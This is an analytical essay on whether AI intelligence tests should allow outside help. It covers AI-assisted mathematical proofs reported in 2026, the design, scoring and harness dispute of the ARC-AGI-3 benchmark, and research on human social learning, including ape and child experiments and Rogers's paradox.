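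AlphaGo Zero is a clear example of individual learning, and it refutes the idea that an AI can only be as good as the people it copies. But it is a poor example of general intelligence. It learned by playing millions of games against itself, which was possible because the rules of Go determine who has won. Chollet warns that skill gained through this much practice is not evidence of general intelligence, so removing the teacher rules out only one of the ways a system can gain skill without it. He wrote in 2019 that neither AlphaGo nor AlphaZero, a later version for several board games, had yet found a use outside board games.

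In February 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a test that lets a system learn from human knowledge, but only up to a fixed date. Developers would train the system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could independently arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Under the proposal, quoted in Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, a system that succeeded would count as AGI. Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues (2026), in *The Einstein Test*, likewise propose to assess AI systems by whether they can rediscover known scientific breakthroughs.

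A system trained this way would learn a great deal from earlier work, including special relativity and the nineteenth-century mathematics of curved space. The question is whether it could go beyond this knowledge, which is more sensible to ask of any learner than whether it started with any. General relativity is a demanding choice because, as Zahavy (2026) points out in *LLMs can't jump*, Einstein had few observations to generalize from. Zahavy argues that language models are good at finding patterns and increasingly good at formal proof, but lack a mechanism for inventing new explanations.

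The test would be difficult to run fairly. A single stray text from after 1911 could spoil it. Even without one, the developers would know about general relativity, and they could steer the system towards it when they chose the training texts, wrote the prompts and decided when to stop. In Chollet's terms, the result might show system-centric generalization but not developer-aware generalization. The test would also be very hard to pass, since physicists in 1911 had the same knowledge and only one of them arrived at the theory by 1915.

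### The open problems of 2026

An unsolved problem doesn't have this flaw, because the developers have no answer to leak. AI systems solved several such problems in 2026.

In May, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture about the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI had not trained the general-purpose model specially for mathematics or aimed it at this problem, which was one of a collection used to evaluate the model. Outside mathematicians checked the proof. In the Scientific American article *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, the mathematician Melanie Wood said that the literature contained very similar ideas, which the model had not credited.

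OpenAI's October result went further. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced a proof by OpenAI's models of the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge posed in 1991. The conjecture says roughly that a wave can focus very sharply only for a short time. Yang Liang (杨亮, 2026), in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破*, a report on the Chinese site DoNews, writes that Larry Guth, Hong Wang and Ruixiang Zhang proved the two-dimensional case in 2019, and that the full conjecture implies the Kakeya conjecture, which Wang and Joshua Zahl proved in three dimensions in 2025. The Kakeya conjecture is about how small a set can be if it contains a line segment in every direction. The new proof covers every dimension for both conjectures, and its key step is an auxiliary differential equation that the model constructed. OpenAI had the proof on October 18 and a version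 in the proof-checking language Lean the next day.

The model's proof of the local smoothing conjecture is difficult to square with the view that models only transmit what people know, because nobody had a proof to pass on. The result still relied on people, who posed the question, proved the early cases, worked out what else would follow and built the software that checked the proof. A defender of the view might argue that the model only combined ingredients already in the literature, but something similar is true of most human mathematics, and we don't usually conclude that the mathematician only transmitted what others knew. Farrell and colleagues had left room for discoveries of this kind, but their comparison of models with library catalogs looks much weaker than it did in 2025.

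The proofs are less decisive about general intelligence. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, which came out before most of them, reasoning models do well wherever they have enough knowledge of a field and an exact way to check their answers. Mathematics offers both, so a skeptic can accept every proof and still doubt that the ability extends to fields without such checks. Under Chollet's formula, an open problem presumably has a high generalization difficulty, but a model that has read most of the published mathematics also has very large priors. The proofs also settled questions that people had already posed. General relativity required someone to come up with the theory as well as work out its consequences, and Zahavy thinks models can't come up with such a theory. The auxiliary equation is some evidence against that view, since nobody had told the model what to construct, though the model had a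 definite target.

The proofs also show how hard it is to establish that a system worked alone. The prompt OpenAI released for another of its 2026 proofs helped the model with persistence more than with mathematics. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that most of it was "scaffolding" to make the model put in the effort, along with instructions to divide the work among as many as 64 agents.

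In a less clear case from September, OpenAI used about 10,000 agents, at a cost of millions of dollars, to solve the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Axios reported in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) that Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had publicly questioned whether the company rushed to pursue a direction it learned about from his research with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. If it did, the agents had a valuable hint, because choosing a promising direction can be much of the work in research, and no benchmark would have recorded that hint.

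In the most famous case, the system openly had human help. On November 20, Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, that he had found together with Anthropic's model Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians verified the proof's 17 million lines of Lean with several proof-checkers. According to a summary of Alpöge's account in *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026), he began with an easier setting and steered the work towards another in which two ideas might fit together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end.

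This is a greater achievement than the unit distance result but weaker evidence of what a model can do by itself. Claude might never have found the right approach without Alpöge, who might not have finished the proof without Claude's help. To find out whether a Claude model could solve the problem alone, somebody would have to test one without help. But the proof is now public, so it may well be in future models' training data before anyone can run that test.

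## ARC-AGI-3: an unaided test in practice

The ARC Prize Foundation avoids the problem of published answers in ARC-AGI-3 by making new puzzles and keeping most of them secret. It set up its own game studio to make them and launched the test in March 2026. Of the 135 games, which the foundation calls environments, 25 are public and anyone can play them. Another 55 are "semi-private". The foundation uses these to test commercial models, which run on their makers' servers, so the games have a small risk of leaking. The last 55 are for the foundation's annual competition, and only a few partners have access to them. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the public games are deliberately easier and share few mechanics with the private ones, so practicing on them should help little.

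### How the games work

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors. On each turn it presses one of up to five keys, undoes its last action or clicks on a cell. Nothing changes between turns, so quick reflexes don't help. A model learns from its prompt that it is playing a game, that it should win and how to format its reply. It has to find out the rest by experiment, including what the keys do, which patches of color are objects and what counts as winning.

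Like the foundation's earlier puzzles, the games require only core knowledge. They contain no letters, numbers or pictures of real things such as flowers, and no conventions such as green for "go". Their names are codes, such as TR87, because a descriptive name might give away the goal. To check that two games were different enough, the designers looked for a single program that could solve both. If that program was no more than half as long as two separate solutions joined together, the games were probably too similar.

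The first level of each game is a tutorial that shows the player what kind of action matters. It is so easy that a player pressing keys at random sometimes wins. Later levels combine what the player has learned so far, and the foundation accepted a game only if a program making a million random moves failed all of them.

So the designer who arranged a game's levels is a teacher of sorts. When human testers kept getting stuck at the same point, the foundation watched replays to find out why, and it sent games that too few people could finish back to their developers. The designers adjusted the games until people could learn from them. Everyone who takes the test gets the same help, which keeps the comparison fair, but unfamiliar problems outside a test rarely start with an easy level.

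The foundation paid 486 members of the public to try 414 candidate games at a testing center in San Francisco. Ten people played each game for the first time, with no instructions and about 20 minutes. A game qualified for the test only if at least two of the ten finished every level.

### How the scoring works

A player's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with a person. For each level, the foundation ranks the people who completed it by their number of actions and takes the one in the middle as the human baseline (with an even number of people, the slower of the middle two). If *h* is the baseline and *a* is the AI's number of actions, the score for the level is

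$$
S = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^2
$$

Suppose the baseline is 10 actions and an AI takes 100. Its efficiency is 10/100, or 0.1, and squaring this gives a score of 1% instead of 10%. An AI that took 20 actions would score 25%. The foundation squares the efficiency so that slow trial and error earns very little.

The 1% example is the foundation's own, but no model could get that score in an official run. To save money, the foundation stops a model once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level. In the example, it would stop the model after 50 actions, and the model would score zero for the unfinished level. The lowest possible score for a completed level is therefore about 4%.

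Only actions in the game count toward the score, so a model can think for any length of time before each move without penalty. Nobody can directly measure the experience term in Chollet's formula, so the number of actions serves as a practical substitute.

Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the last a weight of 5, and the game's score is the weighted average:

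$$
E = \min\left(\frac{1 + 2 + \dots + k}{1 + 2 + \dots + n},\ \frac{1 \cdot S_1 + 2 \cdot S_2 + \dots + n \cdot S_n}{1 + 2 + \dots + n}\right)
$$

Here *n* is the number of levels and *k* is how many the player completed. The first fraction is a cap. A player that completes three levels out of five can get at most 6/15, or 40%, however quickly it finished them. The total score is the average over all games. (The foundation's design rules require at least six levels per game, but its printed formula sets *n* at five.)

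The paper is inconsistent about the maximum score for a level. The prose gives it as 115%, but the printed formula caps efficiency at 1.15 and then squares it, which allows about 132%. The two versions agree for any player slower than the baseline on every level, and neither lets a game's score exceed 100%. They can differ when a player is fast on some levels and slow on others. Suppose a model completes the first four of five levels in half the baseline number of actions, but takes 30 actions on the last level, where the baseline is 20. The last level scores 44% under both versions. For the whole game, the model scores 100% under the printed formula and about 91% under a 115% cap. The discrepancy doesn't affect the very low scores of early 2026, but it could affect scores near the top.

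The foundation also writes that humans can solve 100% of the games. At least two testers finished each game, so this is true of people collectively, but a typical person would score much lower. The baseline for a level excludes everyone who failed to complete it. OpenAI estimates from the foundation's logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

### Why the foundation excluded special harnesses

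When the test came out, the foundation ran every model for its official leaderboard with the same short prompt and no tools. It put results from specially built harnesses on a separate community leaderboard and warned readers not to treat those results as evidence of progress towards AGI.

The foundation had two kinds of special preparation in mind. One is preparation for particular games. To show how far this can go, the foundation released a "harness" that scores 100% on all the public games by replaying human players' moves. The other is preparation for this type of game in general, either by training a model on imitations of the games or by giving it a harness full of suitable strategies. In both cases, some of the credit belongs to the developer. The foundation wants a model to start out like a person who walks into the testing center knowing nothing about the games, and it expects that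 a future AGI will not need "task-specific external handholding".

It also had experimental evidence from before the launch, when it hired researchers to build general harnesses around three public games and then tried the harnesses on the whole public set, which the researchers had not seen. A harness from Duke University let a model write Python code to search and process the record of its earlier moves. On a variant of the game TR87, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% with this one. On another game, BP35, the model scored 0.0% with and without the harness.

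The foundation concludes that a harness's success on games its designers have seen doesn't carry over to games they haven't. The example supports this less than it seems to, because TR87 was not one of the three games the researchers worked from. The harness apparently carried over to one unfamiliar game and failed on another. The TR87 result also shows that Opus 4.6 could read the grids and play well once it had a good way to consult its own history.

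### From under 1% to 100%

At launch, Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, the best of four leading models, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.20%. The foundation also analyzed 160 runs by their successors, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. Both still scored below 1%, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*.

Scores rose quickly in the summer. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 7.78% on July 9 and Claude Opus 5 at 30.16% on July 24. In September, ARC Prize reported GPT-6 Astra's best scores: 62.7% in the Standard harness, which keeps only the model's own notes, and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves its reasoning.

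The foundation published its results for the year on December 4. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100%, again with a provider adapter.

| Model | Date in 2026 | Official or Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
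| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

(The 97.7% for Fable 5.2 comes from the foundation's table, which doesn't name the harness, but it is presumably the adapter result.) The choice of harness changes the models' ranking as well as their scores. Fable 5.2 leads by almost 11 points in the Standard harness, but GPT-6.2 Astra is slightly ahead when each model can use its own company's memory system.

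A model could do well on the foundation's earlier tests and still do poorly on this one. Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Perhaps learning by exploration is a separate ability from finding the rule in a few examples. Developers may also have prepared their models better for the older puzzles, which had been around longer.

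The foundation's annual competition has different rules. Competitors may prepare their systems for the games as much as they like, but the systems must then run on limited hardware without internet access. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56%, and that the $700,000 grand prize went unclaimed.

One of the top-ranked entries used an open-source model on a single graphics card for nine hours. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) explains that the entry's agents learned about a game only through the text in front of them and their own files, where they kept confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts. The entry scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard. Its agents could not contact anyone during the test, but much of the result is due to preparation. Frieder attributes it to many design and training choices,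 none decisive on its own. The official leaderboard is a better guide to what a model can do with a kind of game nobody prepared it for.

### OpenAI's objection

On July 29, between the releases of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI argued that the official harness had made its models look worse than they were. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved open problems in mathematics and finished Pokémon FireRed, so its score of 7.8% on small puzzle games was surprising.

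OpenAI blamed two features of the harness. The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, leaving it with its recent moves and some brief notes. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, so the model gradually lost its record of what it had done as well.

The company replaced both features with settings it already used in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex. One retains the model's reasoning from turn to turn. The other, compaction, summarizes a long history instead of cutting off the beginning. With these settings, GPT-5.6 Sol tripled its score on the public games, to 38.3%, and wrote about a sixth as much text.

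OpenAI has a strong case by the foundation's own standard of treating people and machines alike. The human testers could remember what they had been thinking a minute earlier. A person who forgot their thinking after every move, and had only some notes to go on, would surely play badly too.

ARC Prize also has a reasonable argument for its Standard harness. A common harness makes models from different companies comparable, and the foundation maintains that this one gives a model all the information it needs. The model only has to decide what is worth writing down, which the foundation believes a future AGI should be able to do. Fable 5.2's score of 81.2% suggests that this is a fair requirement, though no model in the table has come close to 100% with the Standard harness.

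Chollet largely accepted the objection. The Decoder quotes him as approving general-purpose settings that "were not developed for ARC-AGI-3" and that any customer can use. He conceded that different settings for different companies could make comparisons less fair, but thought this acceptable "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported". The foundation adopted much the same policy in September.

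Some coverage of the dispute also misleadingly ranked OpenAI's 38.3% above the 30.2% of Claude Opus 5. OpenAI's figure was for the public games, while the foundation's official scores are for the harder semi-private ones. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones with the same harness.

### Help or memory?

Researchers have run GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games in a third harness, Schema, so we can compare the effect of better memory with the effect of human advice. Schema (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*) requires the model to decide which parts of the grid are objects, write the rules of the game as a computer program, test the program against everything that has happened so far, and use it to plan.

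| Harness | GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games | What the harness provides |
|---|---|---|
| Official | 13.3% | Recent moves and brief notes |
| OpenAI's settings | 38.3% | The model's own reasoning, and a summary of older events |
| Schema | 95.4% | A method for working out the rules and planning |

OpenAI's settings are closer to memory than to help, since they only preserve what the model has already seen or thought. Schema's designers didn't tell the model the rules of any game, but they did tell it how to look for them. This is general advice, like a good science teacher's, and it should count as help in a test of unaided learning.

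Some of the extra 57 points may come from second attempts rather than from the advice. Zeng and colleagues first ran the model at a slightly lower level of reasoning effort. When it scored below 80 on a game, they ran that game again at the highest level and kept the better score. Human testers had only one attempt at each game.

Duke's harness lies between these two. Its developers, Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026), argue in *PRO-LONG* that the most important decision in designing a harness is what information to save and how to show it to the model again. Their harness keeps a complete record of the game and lets the model search it with code. This provides memory and a tool, but the model has to work out for itself what to look for.

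One way to classify a harness is by whether it would be just as useful for a task unrelated to the games. Retained reasoning clearly would be, because OpenAI's customers use it for everything from office work to programming. A searchable record probably would be too. Schema's method would suit many scientific problems but would be little help in writing a personal letter. The human replay is useless even for the next game. This criterion is only approximate, because good general advice on how to learn would also be useful almost everywhere and would still come from somebody else.

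GPT-6 Astra's results make the distinction between memory and help less important in practice, because the newer model seems to need less advice. In its notes, it invented a shorthand for the positions of objects, the effects of controls and the steps of its plans. ARC Prize also ran it in the PRO-LONG harness, where it could write code. For a maze with guards, it wrote a program to find a route, then added rules for combat and a model of the guards' patrols, and used another program to check its predictions against what happened. Schema's designers had prescribed a similar method two months earlier, but Astra apparently arrived at it without their instructions. The foundation had predicted in *ARC-AGI-3* that the best ideas from outside harnesses would end up inside the models. This had already happened with step-by-step reasoning, which began as a way of prompting GPT-3.

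Even so, Astra did far better when the harness preserved more of its history. At the highest reasoning effort, it scored 62.7% in the Standard harness and 98.6% with the adapter. The run with the adapter cost a third less, so the improvement did not come from spending more on computation. With reasoning effort set to "none", the scores were 35.2% and 96.7%, an even larger gap. If the model had no hidden reasoning to preserve at that setting, most of this gain presumably came from a fuller record of earlier turns.

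The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* gives the harness too much credit. With the same two forms of memory, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached only 38.3%, and on easier games. Astra also did much better than its predecessor without that memory. Astra's 62.7% in the Standard harness was already above what most people could manage, if OpenAI is right in estimating that the average human tester scored 48% on the easier public set.

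### What a high score shows

A system that does well on ARC-AGI-3 can learn the rules of an unfamiliar game by itself, without much trial and error. With the adapter and at its highest reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This surprised the foundation, which had expected even a model that could finish the games to need far more exploration than a person. Instead, models tend either to fail to understand a game or to play it about as efficiently as people do.

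Astra was much less efficient with money. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 semi-private games. The foundation paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 per game solved. The foundation's definition of AGI requires learning as efficiently as a person, and whether Astra does so even on these games depends on whether one counts actions or dollars. The price will probably fall, so the high cost is a weak reason to dismiss the result.

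A more serious doubt is whether companies prepared their models for the test. The foundation can control which harness it uses, but it can't inspect a company's training data, and it believes that models had trained on puzzles like those in its first two tests. Scores on the third rose from under 1% to almost 100% in about five months. Practice on similar games could explain some of that rise, though there is no published evidence of it comparable to the color codes that revealed Gemini's preparation. The private games make memorization unlikely, and their differences from the public set make practice less useful, but preparation could still have raised the scores.

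The foundation considers Astra's result a major step in the models' ability to generalize, but not AGI. Success on the games is good evidence that a system can learn efficiently in small, closed worlds, but much weaker evidence that it can run a company or choose a research question.

The test also provides no evidence about learning from other people. Some of the games contain other agents whose actions the player must predict, such as the guards in the maze, but none of them teaches the player or answers its questions. A model could get a perfect score even if it ignored good advice or followed bad advice without checking it. The next test in the series may not measure this kind of learning either. According to Faisal, the foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require a system to come up with new ideas.

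## The case for crediting help: how human intelligence depends on other people

In a 1948 report, the mathematician Alan Turing remarked that an isolated man develops no intellectual power. His remark suggests an objection to tests like ARC-AGI-3. Most definitions of AGI use human abilities as the standard, so if much of human intelligence consists in learning from other people, a test that forbids such learning leaves out part of what it claims to measure.

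The complaint depends on the words "consists in", because it holds only if learning from other people is part of intelligence, not just how intelligence develops. Turing's remark is about how it develops. A swimmer may need years of coaching to become fast, but keeping the coach out of the pool doesn't make a race unfair.

### Toddlers and apes

Human brains are about three times as large as those of the other great apes, which may make people better at everything from remembering to planning. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested a rival explanation, the cultural intelligence hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, humans evolved special skills for communicating with others, learning from them and working out what they think, and children use these skills to absorb the language, tools and mathematics of the people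 around them. If that is right, children too young for school should do about as well as apes on problems involving objects, and much better on problems involving other people. If larger brains instead improve every ability, children should do better than apes on both kinds of problem.

The researchers gave the same 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The physical tasks included tracking a reward as it moved, choosing the larger of two amounts and using a stick to reach something. The social tasks included following a person's gaze and solving a problem after watching someone else solve it. The table gives the percentage of correct responses, with some of the individual results.

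| Tasks | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Using a stick to get a reward | 23 | 74 | 38 |
| Finding a reward by its noise | 85 | 61 | 56 |
| **All social tasks** | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Learning from a demonstration | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication | 72 | 57 | 55 |
| Theory of mind | 65 | 40 | 36 |

Children and chimpanzees tied on the physical tasks overall, though each did better on some of them. On the social tasks, the children were right about twice as often as either kind of ape. The cultural intelligence hypothesis predicts this pattern, which is hard to explain if people are better than apes at everything by the same margin.

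The social gap between children and chimpanzees depends heavily on one task, learning from a demonstration, which had only three trials but counts for a third of the social score. Without it, the gap falls from 38 points to 20, which is still large. This task is also the most relevant to the question of help.

Herrmann and colleagues also mention that their results may reflect a general human skill at reasoning about hidden causes, which would include other people's thoughts. The children did better than the apes at three physical tasks that required them to understand a cause without handling anything, such as working out where a reward was from the noise it made. If so, the children's advantage is broader than the hypothesis claims.

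The experiment also doesn't show which skills the children were born with. They had been talking for about a year, so they had already had a lot of practice learning from people. The experimenters were human, which could have put the apes at a disadvantage. Herrmann and colleagues reply that earlier studies found no sign that apes do better with a partner of their own species, and that the children were shyer than the apes with new people and objects.

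### A puzzle box in three stages

Building up a technology takes more than copying one simple solution. In *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture*, Dean, Kendal and colleagues (2012) studied why people improve on each other's inventions over time while other animals seldom, if ever, do. They built a puzzle box with three stages, each depending on the one before. Sliding a door uncovered a small reward. Pressing a button let the door slide further, to a better reward, and turning a dial let it slide further still, to the best one. The animals won carrot, then apple, then grapes, while the children won increasingly large and attractive stickers. The box had two sets of controls, so two players could work side by side and watch each other.

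Four groups of chimpanzees, 33 animals in all, had the box for 30 hours. One chimpanzee reached the third stage and four others reached the second. In each of four more groups, the researchers first trained one female to complete all three stages, but her example did little to help the others. A group of capuchin monkeys had 53 hours, and none got past the second stage. The children, 35 Scottish three- and four-year-olds in eight groups, had only two and a half hours, and 15 of them reached the third stage.

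The children worked on the box together. They gave each other instructions 23 times, such as "push that button there", and gave away 215 of the stickers they had won. They also tended to copy what they had just seen another child do. The chimpanzees and capuchins never taught each other or voluntarily gave food away. Children who received more instruction and more gifts got further. All 15 who reached the last stage had received instruction or gifts or had mostly copied others, while none of the 11 children without such support got that far. Dean and colleagues concluded that teaching, imitation and generosity were directly responsible for the children's success.

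Victoria Horner, a chimpanzee researcher quoted in National Geographic's *Why humans stand on giant shoulders, but chimps and monkeys don’t*, gave reasons to doubt this. She asked whether the children would have shared as readily if they had been working for candy instead of stickers, which are easier to give away than grapes. She also thought the data did not show that chimpanzees entirely lack a culture that builds on itself, though she agreed that humans are much better at it.

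A more basic problem is that Dean and colleagues never gave the box to children on their own. The 11 children without support were a poor substitute, since they could still watch the others and may have received no help because they weren't interested in the box. In *Skills and motivations underlying children’s cumulative cultural learning*, Reindl, Gwilliams and colleagues (2020) gave the same box to 35 children of about the same age, one at a time, for up to 20 minutes each.

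| Highest stage reached | Children in groups | Children alone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 19 |
| First or second | 12 | 7 |
| Third | 15 | 9 |

So a child can solve the whole box without copying, teaching or gifts. The groups did better on average, but mainly because more of those children got started. Reindl and colleagues suspect that company made the children keener to try the box, which would affect motivation more than learning. The difference at the third stage, 15 children against 9, is small enough to be due to chance. But it isn't good evidence that groups make no difference there, because a study with 35 children on each side could easily miss a real effect, and the two sides had very different amounts of time.

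The puzzle box was too easy to settle the question. Reindl and colleagues point out that researchers mean two things by cumulative culture. Some require only that a skill gradually improves as people pass it on. Others also require the result to be more than any one person could reinvent from scratch, as is probably true of the bow and arrow. The box meets only the first condition. Problems that capable adults can't solve alone, even when they badly need to, would be better evidence that people depend on each other.

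### Explorers in the Arctic

The best-known argument of this kind, from Joseph Henrich's 2015 book *The Secret of Our Success*, is that explorers have died in places where local people lived well. *Limits to Learning*, an online essay that applies the book's ideas to AI, gives the example of Arctic expeditions. Many ended in starvation and death because the explorers lacked Inuit knowledge, such as how to build igloos, hunt the local animals and make suitable clothing. The explorers had every reason to think hard, so if human intelligence were mainly the ability to solve new problems alone, they should have been able to work out at least some of these methods in time.

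The essay also gives the example of Roman numerals. The Romans used them for centuries without inventing the Hindu-Arabic system, which has a zero and makes arithmetic far easier. European scholars learned that system from Arabic texts in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries. Children now learn it at school, but this doesn't show that they are more intelligent than every Roman engineer.

Both examples show that people owe much of what they can do to others, but they are less useful for comparing how intelligent people are. The Inuit had generations to find methods that worked, while an expedition had a few months and could not survive many mistakes. In Chollet's terms, the Inuit had far larger priors. He could accept everything in the story and still say that it is about skill. An expedition that starved is also a cherry-picked example of human ability. *Limits to Learning* gives the same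 warning about the moon landing, because it happened to succeed.

A group of capable adults in an unfamiliar place may not have time to work out for themselves what a local child learns by growing up there. Some skills are slow and dangerous to learn by exploration, so a good learner needs to be good at learning them from other people.

### Why copying may not pay

Rogers (1988), in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, used a simple model to show that copying doesn't necessarily make a species better off, even though it saves so much trouble.

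Imagine a species (Rogers called it the snerdwump) in a world where one behavior at a time is right. The right behavior is worth 10 points and any other is worth nothing. Individual learners always find the right one, but the search costs them 4 points in time and danger, so they end up with 6. Copiers pay nothing and adopt the behavior of a random member of the previous generation. In each generation, there is a one-in-five chance that the world changes and makes all the old behavior wrong. (In Rogers's own version there are only two behaviors and the wrong one does harm, but the averages come out the same.)

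Nearly everyone the first copier could copy is an individual learner who was right a generation ago, and there is an 80% chance that the world has not changed since. The copier therefore gets 8 points on average, 2 more than the individual learners. It has more offspring, which are also copiers, so the share of copiers grows.

But copiers then start to copy other copiers, whose information is older. When half the population copies, half of the copiers get information that is one generation old, a quarter get information that is two generations old, an eighth get information that is three generations old, and so on. These are worth 8, 6.4 and 5.12 points on average, and the whole series comes to 6.67. In general, if *b* is the value of the right behavior, *p* the share of copiers and *u* the chance that the world changes, a copier can expect

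$$
\frac{b\,(1-p)(1-u)}{1-p(1-u)}
$$

With *b* = 10 and *u* = 0.2, this gives the following averages.

| Share of copiers | A copier gets | An individual learner gets | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 8.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 25% | 7.5 | 6.0 | 6.4 |
| 50% | 6.7 | 6.0 | 6.3 |
| 62.5% | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 90% | 2.9 | 6.0 | 3.2 |
| 100% | 0 | – | 0 |

Copiers stop spreading when they reach 62.5% of the population, because at that point copiers and learners do equally well. The average is again 6, the same as before anyone copied. Each copier avoids the effort of learning but adds nothing to what the population knows about the current state of the world. If everyone copies, nobody notices when the world changes. Researchers call this result Rogers's paradox because people usually assume that culture makes a species more successful.

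The population does gain while copiers are fairly rare. The average peaks at about 6.4, when 37% of the population copies. But copiers still do better than individual learners at that point, so they keep spreading until the gain is gone. Competition between individuals causes this loss, so it can be avoided if someone decides how many will copy. For example, a company that runs a team of AI agents could assign some of them to explore.

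The paradox also depends on a changing world. *Model 18*, an online tutorial, simulates 10,000 agents in which individual learners find the right behavior only half the time. About 80% of the agents end up as copiers, and the population does no better than individual learners would. In a second version, the world never changes, so old answers stay right. Copiers then take over almost completely, and the population does much better on average than individual learners would.

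AI researchers have a similar worry. In *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence*, Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues (2024) warn that when invention takes a lot of effort, imitation may crowd it out and leave less worth imitating. They add that an AI can only imitate behavior that already exists in what it learns from, so imitation alone can't produce a steady stream of inventions.

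### Copying first and checking

Rogers took it as obvious that culture helps people and asked what the model had left out. The model's copiers choose whom to copy at random instead of preferring successful individuals or useful behavior. They never improve what they copy, so its value can only decay. They also copy regardless of how good the available information is.

Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda (2007), in *Critical social learning*, changed the last of these assumptions. Their critical learner copies first, sees whether the copied behavior works and explores alone if it doesn't. Suppose everyone in the example learns this way. Everyone in the previous generation ended up with the right behavior, either by copying it or by finding it, so a copied behavior works unless the world has just changed. Four times in five, a critical learner gets 10 points for free. The fifth time, it has to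 explore and gets 6. Its average is

$$
0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 6 = 9.2
$$

This is well above the 6 points of a population that only explores. It is also more than the 8 points a pure copier would get among critical learners, so pure copiers can't take over.

The sum includes no penalty for checking. If checking subtracted more than 1.2 points, pure copiers would do better than critical learners and start to spread again. In a more general model, Enquist and colleagues found that critical learning always beats pure copying and usually beats pure exploration, but other strategies can displace it when copying is very inaccurate or carries a large penalty, or when the world changes very fast.

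A learner can also explore first and copy only if that fails. This would be pointless in the example, because exploration never fails and always loses the learner 4 points, but it could make sense for somebody who loses little by exploring and often gets stuck. *Rogers' paradox recast and resolved* compares both strategies with pure copying and pure exploration in a model where agents have locations. In that model, pure copying sometimes raises the average, but it can also spread when it makes the population worse off than if everyone explored alone.

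All of this depends on the learner being able to tell that a copied behavior has failed. That is easy when a door doesn't open, but much harder with a diet or an investment strategy, which can seem fine for years. The reply to Rogers therefore works best for learners with good judgment about what they have copied. An AI that follows every hint it receives is closer to Rogers's copiers, even if it scores well when the hints are right.

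### A source of intelligence or a part of it?

The evidence that other people build human intelligence is strong. The examples of the explorers and the Roman numerals support this claim directly, as does the fact that children start out level with chimpanzees on physical problems but later learn algebra. Someone can accept this and still defend unaided tests, though. The people who tried the ARC-AGI-3 games had spent their lives learning from others, and the models had trained on enormous amounts of human writing. Both then took the test alone, much as pupils sit an exam after years of lessons.

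Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues object to seeing intelligence "solipsistically", as a property of a single agent without a social setting. Much of their argument is also about where intelligence comes from. They point out that other agents can build a learner's ability without teaching it anything, by being the right kind of opponent. A beginner program that trained only against a grandmaster would never win, so it would have no successes to learn from. If it played against copies of itself, its opponents would improve at the same pace. This is a good reason to train AI systems among other agents, but it leaves open how to test them afterwards.

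The most relevant evidence that learning from others is part of intelligence comes from the chimpanzees that had a trained demonstrator, most of which got little from her. Good examples aren't enough, because the learner also needs the ability to use them, and that ability belongs to the individual. A talent for imitation is therefore an individual difference, which is a problem for the argument in *Limits to Learning*. *Limits to Learning* concludes that the difference in individual intelligence between humans and chimpanzees is "small to none" because imitation accounts for the rest. If intelligence is the ability to acquire skills efficiently, a learner who gets more out of the same demonstration is more intelligent, at least in that respect.

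Critical learning strengthens the case because it requires more than imitation. The learner has to decide whom to copy, notice when the result is bad and know when to start exploring. Most people would call these judgments intelligent, and a system can't make them in a test where nobody offers advice.

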